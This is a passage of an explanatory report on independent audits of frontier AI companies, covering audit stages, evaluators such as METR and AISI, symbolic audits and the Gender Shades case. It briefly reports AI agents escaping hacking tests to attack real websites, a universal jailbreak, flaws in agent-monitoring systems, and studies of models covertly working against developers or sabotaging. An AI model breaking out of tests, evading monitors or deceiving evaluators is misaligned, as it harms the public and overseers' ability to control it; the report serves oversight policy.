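# Independent Audits of Frontier AI Companies: What They Are For and How to Tell an Effective Audit from a Symbolic One

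## What a third-party audit of a frontier AI company is

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI company, an outside body examines whether the company's safety claims, controls and conduct meet written criteria, then reports its conclusion. Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They keep confidential much of the information relevant to those models' safety, such as security arrangements and the internal arguments before a release. Shareholders have a similar problem with a company's books, which is addressed by having a qualified outsider read the books and publish an opinion on them. The practice is still new in AI. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require such an audit every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

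### The terms

Definitions of a frontier AI developer differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with 48 authors from evaluation groups, universities and think tanks, defines a frontier model as one that performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general tests. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends one. The Illinois act, as the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary describes it, applies to anyone who trains a highly advanced model with exceptionally large amounts of computing power, but many of the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. A small company with a very capable model could therefore be a frontier developer under the proposal's definition and still be exempt from many of the duties in Illinois.

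A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks. It contains many of the promises that auditors check. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires large developers to write, implement and publish one. In Illinois, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover catastrophic risk assessment and reduction, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks from a company's internal use of its own models.

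The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins with a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The California Legislature's earlier definition, from 2025, begins the same way.

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, which causes trouble when the words appear in a contract or statute. An evaluation tests what a model can or tends to do. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, to include the study of organisations as well as models. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such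 as a company's figure for the computing power used in training. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Assurance here means the degree of confidence the evidence justifies.

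Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model above a certain level of hacking ability without tested safeguards. An evaluator measures the model's hacking ability. Verification would establish that the tested version was the one the company released. The auditor needs both results and must then judge whether the company kept its promise and how far the evidence supports that judgement.

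OpenAI's definition focuses more on the model. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as "evaluations conducted on frontier models" that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety capabilities and mitigations. A company could commission many such assessments without opening its release decisions to outside review.

### Insiders, business partners and outsiders

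AI companies already test their own models, and their staff know the systems better than any outside auditor will. But Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead, and they cite research on how close-knit teams suppress their own doubts.

A business partner is a harder case. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company for a period with access to internal systems. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two firms already run a joint business group. When Anthropic (2025) announced that group, it said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its model Claude. Accenture is legally separate from Anthropic and may do careful work, but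 it has a good deal of other business to lose if the relationship sours. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

A full outsider has no such dealings, but usually has too little access. Brundage and colleagues observe that assessors without conflicts of interest often cannot see enough to judge the risk. An arrangement can easily have either independence or access without the other.

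### One audit from engagement to follow-up

When a developer must show each year that it followed its own safety framework, the audit has six stages: engagement, planning, evidence, factual correction, report and follow-up. Brundage and colleagues make many recommendations about how these stages should work, but actual practice often differs.

At *engagement*, the parties settle who the auditor is, what the work will cost, how long it will last and who may publish what. If a law requires an audit but specifies nothing else, the company picks the auditor and pays the bill. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want compulsory disclosure of financial ties. At the end of 2025, they found that contracts were custom-written and confidential, and that regulators and the public rarely saw the terms.

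*Planning* sets the scope and the audit criteria, which are the written requirements the auditor judges its findings against. These criteria come from law, industry practice, and the safety framework, which the company wrote itself. To offset the company's influence over the criteria, the auditor under the proposal defines its own measures instead of validating ones the company has preselected, and it can adjust the scope when something unexpected turns up.

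During the *evidence* stage the auditor tests models, reads records and interviews staff. Depending on the scope, it may need model internals, details of training, governance records or figures on how the company allocates computing power. The auditor decides what to request, but the company can refuse where the contract and the law allow, and any refusal limits every later stage.

Next the auditor shows the company its draft findings for *factual correction*. The company may point out mistakes, but only the auditor should decide whether a conclusion changes. Some evaluators need the company's approval to publish, which lets the company do much more than correct facts. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post before publication.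 METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

The auditor's *report* gives the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning, along with any recommendations. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full text to the board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while outsiders receive a summary or a version with sensitive information redacted. Disputes are most likely over material findings, meaning those that could change a reasonable reader's judgement of the company's safety or compliance.

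*Follow-up* is largely outside the auditor's control. The company decides what to fix, and a board, a regulator, an insurer or a large customer decides whether to accept its response. The audit's conclusion also becomes outdated as developers change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues think a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would state the conditions under which each conclusion is valid, let it lapse when those conditions no longer hold, and require a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

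### Who does the work now

METR published a correction after its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude led some people to think of it as an auditor. It wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited either model, and that the work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations. It gave three reasons. First, everything took place under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. Second, there was no formal expectation that the results would inform a decision to deploy. Third, METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, let alone an audit. With GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the final version, which OpenAI had improved in ways relevant to the risks under study.

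By 2026, access had improved considerably. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a second version without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it generates before answering. METR still did not have the right to publish freely. Brundage and colleagues count another METR project, a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. But they also say that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist in December 2025. They probably mean that isolated reviews had reached the lowest level but no company had undergone the whole procedure.

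Other specialist evaluators work on particular questions. OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assignments are listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish. As ITPro describes them, none of the four assignments is to judge whether OpenAI followed its safety framework.

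Security firms such as Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills for OpenAI, look for weaknesses by carrying out attacks or setting attack exercises. They can show that a weakness exists, but they do not normally judge the conduct of the whole company. Financial auditing has established norms for handling conflicts of interest and telling error from fraud, which AI evaluators mostly lack, but accounting firms would need technical staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in an interview with Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team must have a counterpart for each role on the development team.

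Government institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both expertise and public standing. Their testing before release has found problems that developers then fixed. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* confirms that they work with the company under voluntary agreements, and the testing of GPT-5.5 showed the limits of this arrangement. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Outsiders therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked. An auditor with a right to follow up would have tested the fix.

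Demand for firmer outside scrutiny rose quickly in 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* attributes much of the new interest to an episode in which AI agents attacked real business and government websites while undergoing tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI confirmed that models in a test run by Irregular had reached the public internet, and METR helped to investigate the best-known case, the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, and executives of six technology companies later signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent external review. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for evaluators, nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling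 for independent evaluations, and California's governor signed two laws on the subject. Some of this demand predated the summer's disclosures. Illinois legislators had passed their audit bill by the end of May, and the California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says that a consensus for testing before release had been growing among lawmakers for several years.

### Symbolic audits

An audit can satisfy whoever demanded it and still be useless. An audit is symbolic if it meets the formal requirement but could not have revealed a serious failure, or if no one would have had to act on such a finding.

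An audit fails on the first question if the danger lies in how a company uses an unreleased model internally and the auditor, however skilled, sees only the public product. It fails on the second if the auditor sees everything and writes a damning report, but sends it to executives who don't have to reply. Neither good intentions nor the outcome of a particular audit can settle these questions, since a thorough auditor may find nothing wrong. A drafter can test the proposed terms against a failure that some company has already disclosed, by asking at which of the six stages the auditor would have come across it and who would then have had to act.

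The worry that audits can be symbolic is older than AI. In *The Audit Society*, Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental and teaching audits joined financial ones. He traced the growth to political demands and argued that people came to expect more of audits than audits could deliver. His subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, describes a process in which organisations learn to produce records that an auditor can check, the auditor checks them, and everyone takes comfort that a check took place. It is less certain how often this happens. In *The audit society – second thoughts*, Power (2000) conceded that many of his claims needed more empirical support and that researchers had yet to show that the explosion was not just British.

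Sociologists had already described how organisations come to behave this way. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt structures that society regards as proper, because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, but keep those structures separate from their daily work. Inspection threatens to expose the gap, so these organisations try to minimise inspection or turn it into ceremony (AcaWiki, *Institutionalized organizations*).

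Lauren Edelman studied the same thing in employment law. The US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, according to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*. Many set up procedures that looked like compliance but changed little, and judges eventually let those procedures shape how they read the law. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, writing about Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), identifies three conditions that Edelman held responsible: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for the organisations subject to it.

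All three are present in frontier AI. Krywko notes that there is no standard yet for what a rigorous audit involves. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one is only weak evidence that a company's precautions work. And auditors, lawyers and consultants will do much of the interpreting. Discrimination law and AI safety differ in many ways, so this is only an analogy, but it gives a reason to expect symbolic audits even where nobody sets out to deceive.

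People close to the new laws disagree about whether making audits mandatory helps. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test models just for show, to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that an organisation assessed only because the law requires it is more likely to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. The two views are compatible if the legal minimum is high enough. A law that requires a company to hire an auditor but sets no rules on access or follow-up allows the company to pass with a symbolic audit.

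## Deciding what the audit should achieve

Anyone drafting an audit requirement has to decide early what the audit should change, since that settles who needs to read the report and what the auditor must put in it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) similarly says of AI audits in general that an account of how someone assessed a system is incomplete without the reason for the assessment and its goal. People who call for audits of frontier AI companies usually want the public to know more, the companies to behave differently, or lawmakers to have evidence for new rules. In each case the auditor's finding has to reach someone who can act on it, and it can fail to do so at several points.

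### How each purpose works, and where it fails

Public awareness depends on people outside the company, such as customers, journalists, campaigners and voters, learning which company has the problem and how serious it is. They can then stop buying the product, complain to a regulator, sue, or put enough public pressure on the company that it responds. They can't do this if the report doesn't name the company, if the company has redacted the important part, or if only specialists can understand it.

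Readers may also have no useful way to respond. A parent who learns that a chatbot encourages self-harm can take it off a child's phone, but can do little beyond writing to a politician on learning that a company cannot monitor its own AI agents. For dangers that arise inside frontier companies, public awareness therefore mostly serves the other two purposes. Publicity can even mislead. In their proposal for frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues point to an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud although auditors promise much less.

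To change business practices, an audit finding has to reach someone inside the company with the authority to delay a release or pay for a repair. It also has to be detailed enough to act on, often more detailed than anyone would want to publish. Sometimes the report reaches only the safety staff, who may already have agreed with it. An audit can also fail in ways that are harder to spot, such as when the company repairs only what the auditor measured and leaves related weaknesses alone, or announces a repair that nobody checks.

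Lawmakers need a broader view than one company's audit provides. One company's fault may be bad luck, so they need to know whether several companies share it, whether existing law covers it, and what a workable rule would require. They can then write a bill, fund a regulator or call executives to a hearing. Confidential reports written under different contracts help little, because nobody can compare them. Lawmakers may not act even on good evidence until something goes wrong, so an audit that led to a law before a disaster would be unusual. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people, and that aviation standards rose sharply after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956.

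### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

Facial analysis provides the best-documented case of companies changing a product after an outside AI audit. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies faces as male or female. Gender Shades, their study, used photographs of parliamentarians that included far more women and darker-skinned people than the usual test sets. The software did well on lighter-skinned men and badly on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 without naming the companies, and published them with the names in February 2018.

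Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then examined whether the publicity had made any difference. In August 2018 they repeated the test on the same photographs, which the researchers had not released to the companies or the public. They added two companies, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos. In the table below, the gap is the difference in error rate between the groups that each product classified best and worst.

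| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | No test | 6.6% | No test | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | No test | 8.7% | No test | 31.4 points |

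All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

Being named seems to have mattered. The group that the audit named improved the most, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they could have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The two groups also differed in other ways. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police forces were using its product, and Kairos because it had already responded in public to the first study, so Kairos knew about the findings even though the audit had not named it.

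IBM's response also shows why it matters who chooses the measure. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, counting only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. The follow-up audit measured 16.97%. An auditor who accepted IBM's measure would have reported an error rate about a fifth as high.

The fixes were also narrow. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. When IBM built a more varied collection of faces to address the problem, it took the photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

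### Withdrawals and bans

In June 2020 the companies went much further than repairs. IBM told Congress it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until there was a federal law on it. The audits may have contributed to some of this. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, IBM cited bias as its reason, though Microsoft spoke of human rights and Amazon gave no specific reason.

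The timing suggests a more immediate cause. More than two years had passed since Gender Shades named the companies, but only about two weeks since a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) described Amazon's decision in the context of the protests that followed his death, and *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology* (Axios, 2020) placed it amid a nationwide push for police reform. IBM's letter to Congress also called for police reform (Fortune, 2020).

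Other people had been pressing Amazon for years. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition in 2018, and the software matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots. Shareholders voted on several proposals about Amazon's surveillance products two weeks before the suspension. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* quotes an analyst at Access Now, a digital rights group, who credits the suspension to years of pressure from civil society groups, investors and other advocates.

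These explanations overlap with the audit, because a letter from Amazon shareholders and letters to federal agencies from then-Senator Kamala Harris cited Gender Shades. Gender Shades probably gave better arguments to people who already wanted a change and had some means of demanding it. Nobody has shown how much longer the companies would have kept selling if the audit had not been done.

The local bans are even harder to attribute. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville were among the first cities to restrict or ban the technology, helped by coordinated campaigns such as one run by the ACLU. Finding unequal error rates gives a company a reason to make its product more accurate, and three companies did so. The error rates also helped opponents of police surveillance make their case, but many of them would object to an accurate system too, perhaps more strongly.

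### Which AI audits led to action

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed a much larger body of work, consisting of 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and selected audits by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government agencies. They looked for documented consequences, from a fine or a redesigned product to press coverage of a neglected harm.

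Most academic audits had no clear effect. The researchers usually aimed to publish and seldom asked anyone for a specific change. Only 14% of the abstracts for studies of particular products, models or algorithms used the word "accountability".

Journalists had the most effect. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that stopped Facebook from using an advertising tool for housing ads, and to the end of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups were also effective, often through the courts. The ACLU, for example, won an injunction against Idaho welfare cuts determined by an algorithm.

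What government bodies achieved varied with their powers. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office can punish companies, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. NIST's guidance has influenced American debate, but NIST cannot enforce it, and Birhane and colleagues found no NIST audit that had a specific effect.

The consultancies had the fewest results to show. One of them, ORCAA, audited the hiring software of a company called HireVue, which commissioned the audit and defined its scope. HireVue later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, and the complaint seems to have influenced the decision more than the audit did. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis and said the audit was too general to support any specific demand.

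Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goal, target, scope and communication matter more than its timing or the type of auditor. Audits with a named target and a stated demand did better, because the company had something definite to answer. They add that too narrow a scope can hide the wider problem, and that some harms, such as the concentration of corporate power, are not suited to auditing at all.

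Their evidence describes successful audits better than it measures how often audits succeed. They picked ProPublica and The Markup for their prominence, which comes partly from investigations that had consequences. Including every investigation that led nowhere would make journalism look less effective. Consultancies keep most of their work confidential, so some of their effects may be invisible.

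The review is also difficult to apply to frontier AI because nobody can test an unreleased model without the company's help, whereas a reporter can test Facebook's advertising from the outside. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", even if it is a separate organisation. On that definition, almost every third-party audit of a frontier company would be internal, and closer to the consultancies' work than to the journalism that achieved so much. They say that requirements for external reporting and standards of conduct are especially important for internal auditors, who have better access but may struggle to speak freely about their findings or get anyone to act on them.

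### The added case for frontier audits

Brundage and colleagues claim several other benefits for frontier audits, though the evidence for them is uneven. Auditors could check statements that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. Insurers, investors and customers could make better decisions, and companies would be under less pressure to cut corners.

The claim about confidential statements has the most support. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could see what the public would miss. A year later, METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff about how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR compared Anthropic's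 August 2026 public risk report with a private version and other internal evidence, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". No outsider could have reached that conclusion from published documents.

METR estimated that Anthropic's combined benchmark score was improving 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR warned that the speed-up might be confined to well-specified tasks, and its staff disagreed about parts of the analysis. But Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of the analysis's conclusions matched his own. Six months earlier, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had criticized the company's argument for overlooking the possibility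 of a large speed-up before AI could do the research entirely by itself.

The claim about insurers, investors and customers is plausible, but Brundage and colleagues support it mainly by reasoning and analogy. Some insurers exclude all harm from AI because they cannot estimate it, and audits could give them standardised information for setting prices. A government department that lacks AI experts could rely on an audit instead of doing its own tests. The best historical support comes from aviation, where industry leaders backed federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought the aeroplane would never reach its commercial potential without them. For AI, the proposal cites a draft underwriting standard from the AI Underwriting Company, which employs two of the authors and would presumably benefit if audits became normal. None of this shows that an insurer has lowered a premium, or a customer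 changed supplier, because of a frontier audit. Investors at least had a reason to read METR's findings about Anthropic, which appeared shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public.

Brundage and colleagues also cite research from other industries in which auditing made organisations' claims more credible. This benefits the organisations, but a symbolic audit could have the same effect. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit could also help a company, or a business that uses its models, show in court that it took reasonable care. But if judges accepted any audit as proof of care, even a symbolic one, they would repeat what Edelman described in employment law, where having a procedure came to be treated as compliance.

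The claim about cutting corners depends heavily on who takes part. A company that expects an outside review may invest in safeguards earlier, and if all its rivals face the same review, none can gain by skipping it. But Brundage and colleagues admit that audits cost money and that if only some companies agree to them, the responsible ones will be at a disadvantage. Their argument therefore supports requiring audits of every company much better than it supports voluntary audits.

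Public ratings provide a little evidence that companies compete on safety. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored companies' published safety frameworks in October 2024 and again in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Meta improved enough to overtake Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high in the first round. Meta may have improved because the earlier score embarrassed it, or it may have been writing a better framework anyway. Ratings of published documents also don't show whether a company follows its framework.

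Anthropic's experience is less encouraging. METR reviewed the company's work repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and its chief executive publicly called for a slower pace, yet its models improved faster than before. The reviews may still have been useful, since METR had no power to slow the company down and Anthropic might have taken more risks without them. But information about a dangerous race does not stop it, and could even encourage rivals to speed up if they learn how the leader is moving so fast.

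### What outside reviews have changed at frontier companies

There is some direct evidence that companies fix flaws found by outside evaluators. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found flaws in the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. But the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

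These cases follow the route for changed business practices quite closely. Outsiders found a specific problem and told people who could fix it, and the company says it was fixed. In both cases, though, the company had agreed to the exercise and wanted to know about weaknesses in its defences. Fixing such weaknesses seldom requires a company to give up a product or miss a launch date. None of these reviews ended in a cancelled release, which would be much stronger evidence.

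Companies also change what they write. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a revision METR received on 3 March. METR expected the content of the published report to follow the revision. More accurate statements help anyone who relies on them, but a company can correct its description of a risk without reducing the risk.

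Most of the evidence so far on what leads to new laws concerns incidents such as the summer's attacks by AI agents, not auditors' reports. METR's findings on the speed of Anthropic's research may yet influence legislation, but they are too recent for anyone to know.

None of this work isolates the effect of an audit. Raji and Buolamwini came closest, but they had no baseline measurement for the companies the original audit left out. Birhane and colleagues had no comparison group. The frontier companies that were reviewed had volunteered, and incidents, new laws and press coverage were all pushing in the same direction that year. A legislature could get better evidence by having every company measured in the same way before its requirement takes effect, then introducing audits at different times for different companies. Even then, the answer would be rough because there are only a few frontier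 developers.

### When the purposes conflict

The most useful report for a company may be unfit for publication. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. There are good reasons to keep the full report private, since staff may speak more openly to evaluators and a detailed list of ways around a monitoring system would help attackers. But readers of the summary could not judge how serious the flaws were, and The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what had been redacted.

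Anthropic's case is harder, because the confidential material concerned a danger to everyone. The public learned METR's main conclusion and some of the figures, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that the published text left out some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of what might slow its progress.

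McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Either reason could be sincere, but McCandlish works for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the text the company removed for safety and how much for business. A regulator could determine this from the full report.

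It is also unclear who should act on the findings. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra read them together with Anthropic's safety framework and thought the company had already crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood. The company would decide whether the outside researchers' findings meant that its own commitments now applied. An audit of compliance with the framework would have given that judgement to the auditor.

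Lawmakers and companies want auditors to spend their time on different things. An auditor has to ask every company the same questions to compare them, but finding an unexpected weakness in one company means following up whatever looks odd. Investors have narrower interests than the public, since a danger that falls mainly on outsiders may have little effect on the share price. If audits are voluntary, a company may not invite back an auditor who embarrasses it. Brundage and colleagues accept that no single kind of audit can serve every purpose, which is one reason they propose several levels of assurance.

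A drafter can reduce these conflicts by choosing a main purpose and asking for separate reports based on the same evidence. The company and a regulator might receive the technical findings, while the public receives the conclusion, a statement of how serious it is and a description of what is missing. If the main purpose is to warn the public, the company should not have final approval of the public report. The table below gives the minimum for each purpose.

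| Purpose | Intended reader | What the auditor must report | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public awareness | Customers, journalists, campaigners and voters | The company's name, the problem in plain words, its seriousness and the kind of information left out | People hear that an audit took place but cannot find out what was wrong |
| Changed business practices | Executives and directors who can delay a release or fund a repair | The exact fault, its cause and a way to test the repair | The company announces a repair that no outsider has checked |
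| New laws | Legislators, their staff and regulators | Answers to the same questions for every company, and any gaps in existing law | Nobody can compare the reports, and lawmakers wait for an incident |
| Checking confidential claims | Anyone who relies on the company's public statements | Which claims the auditor compared with internal evidence, and where the two differ | The auditor repeats the company's account without seeing the records |
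| Informing insurers, investors and customers | Underwriters, shareholders and purchasing staff | Dated, comparable findings about losses that these readers could bear | Audited and unaudited companies get the same prices, cover and contracts |
| Less pressure to cut corners | Rival companies and regulators | Whether each competitor met the same requirements | Careful companies pay for audits while their rivals opt out |

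## Setting what is audited and against which standard

After settling on a purpose, drafters have to decide what the auditor will examine and which standard it will apply. An auditor that examines too little may never see the dangerous part of the company. If the standard is too loose, the auditor may see the danger and still have to pass the company.

### A model, a product or the whole company

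The narrowest audit covers a single model. The auditor receives a fixed version, tests what it can do and reports the results. This is relatively cheap, and other testers can repeat it. Most outside assessments of frontier AI have taken this form. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments up to December 2025 concentrated on what models can do and tend to do, and seldom covered safeguards or how companies make decisions.

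A model's behaviour depends heavily on the software around it, so a company can change the risk by adding a search tool, loosening a filter or letting the model run code. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm when other software links many of its actions. Strong controls may also make a model with alarming abilities fairly safe. An audit of the deployed product accounts for these effects because the auditor tests the model with its tools, filters and other controls in place.

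An audit that covers only a frontier company's public product misses its research models, versions with weaker guardrails for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. A company may also protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

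They call it an abstraction error to treat a conclusion about one part as a conclusion about the whole company. They would rather audit the company itself, including its computing hardware and its safety decisions. Hardware records matter because unexplained use of computing power may point to a model the auditor has not been told about. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the same shift from auditing models to auditing organisations, along with the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety evaluations deception-proof.

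The summer's attacks by AI agents show how much the choice of what to audit matters. An auditor looking only at public products would have had no reason to examine the tests during which the agents broke out. A model audit might have measured how well the agents could hack, but only an auditor examining the company's testing arrangements would have asked whether the agents could reach the internet.

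A company-wide audit leaves less of a fixed budget for each model and needs people with very different skills. Because these skills differ, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues distinguish audits of models, security and governance in *Public vs Private Bodies*. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the combined result.

The drafter also has to say which harms are in scope. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security failures, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. By their reading, the California and New York laws leave out the last kind, while the EU's code of practice covers part of it.

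### Promises, controls and remaining risk

Suppose a company promises to put a filter on a model that is good at hacking. An auditor could ask whether the company installed the filter, whether the filter stops attackers, and whether the remaining danger is small enough to accept.

An auditor can usually tell from records whether the company kept its promise. To find out whether the filter works, someone has to attack it. The company may have installed the filter as promised even though any competent hacker can get around it. A company can also break a promise without creating any danger, for example by skipping a test that no longer provides any information.

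Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on values. A filter that stops 99% of attempts might be good enough against spam but far too weak against requests for help with a biological weapon. An auditor can estimate the risk and say how uncertain the estimate is, but has no special authority to decide how much danger the public should bear. A legislature or regulator can set that level. If neither does, the auditor will probably use the company's own threshold.

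An audit can mislead readers who think the auditor answered a different question from the one required. Under the Illinois act, for instance, the question is whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework, and a reader could easily mistake a yes for a finding that the company is safe.

### Rewriting a vague promise

Auditing a company against its own framework gives it an incentive to make vague commitments. A company that promises to stop at a specific threshold can fail the audit much more easily than one that promises "appropriate" measures, since almost anything could count as appropriate. If customers and regulators look only at whether a company passed, being precise puts a company at a disadvantage.

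Suppose four companies each promise, "We will test new models for dangerous hacking ability before release, where appropriate." One tests every model for a month. Another tests none, because a manager wrote a memo saying the previous model was harmless. A third tests an early version and then trains it further. The fourth lets its whole staff use the model for three months before testing, because it says internal use isn't a release. All four can say they kept the promise. An auditor that disagreed would have to apply its own idea of "appropriate", and the company could fairly reply that it had never agreed to that.

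A version that an auditor could check might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

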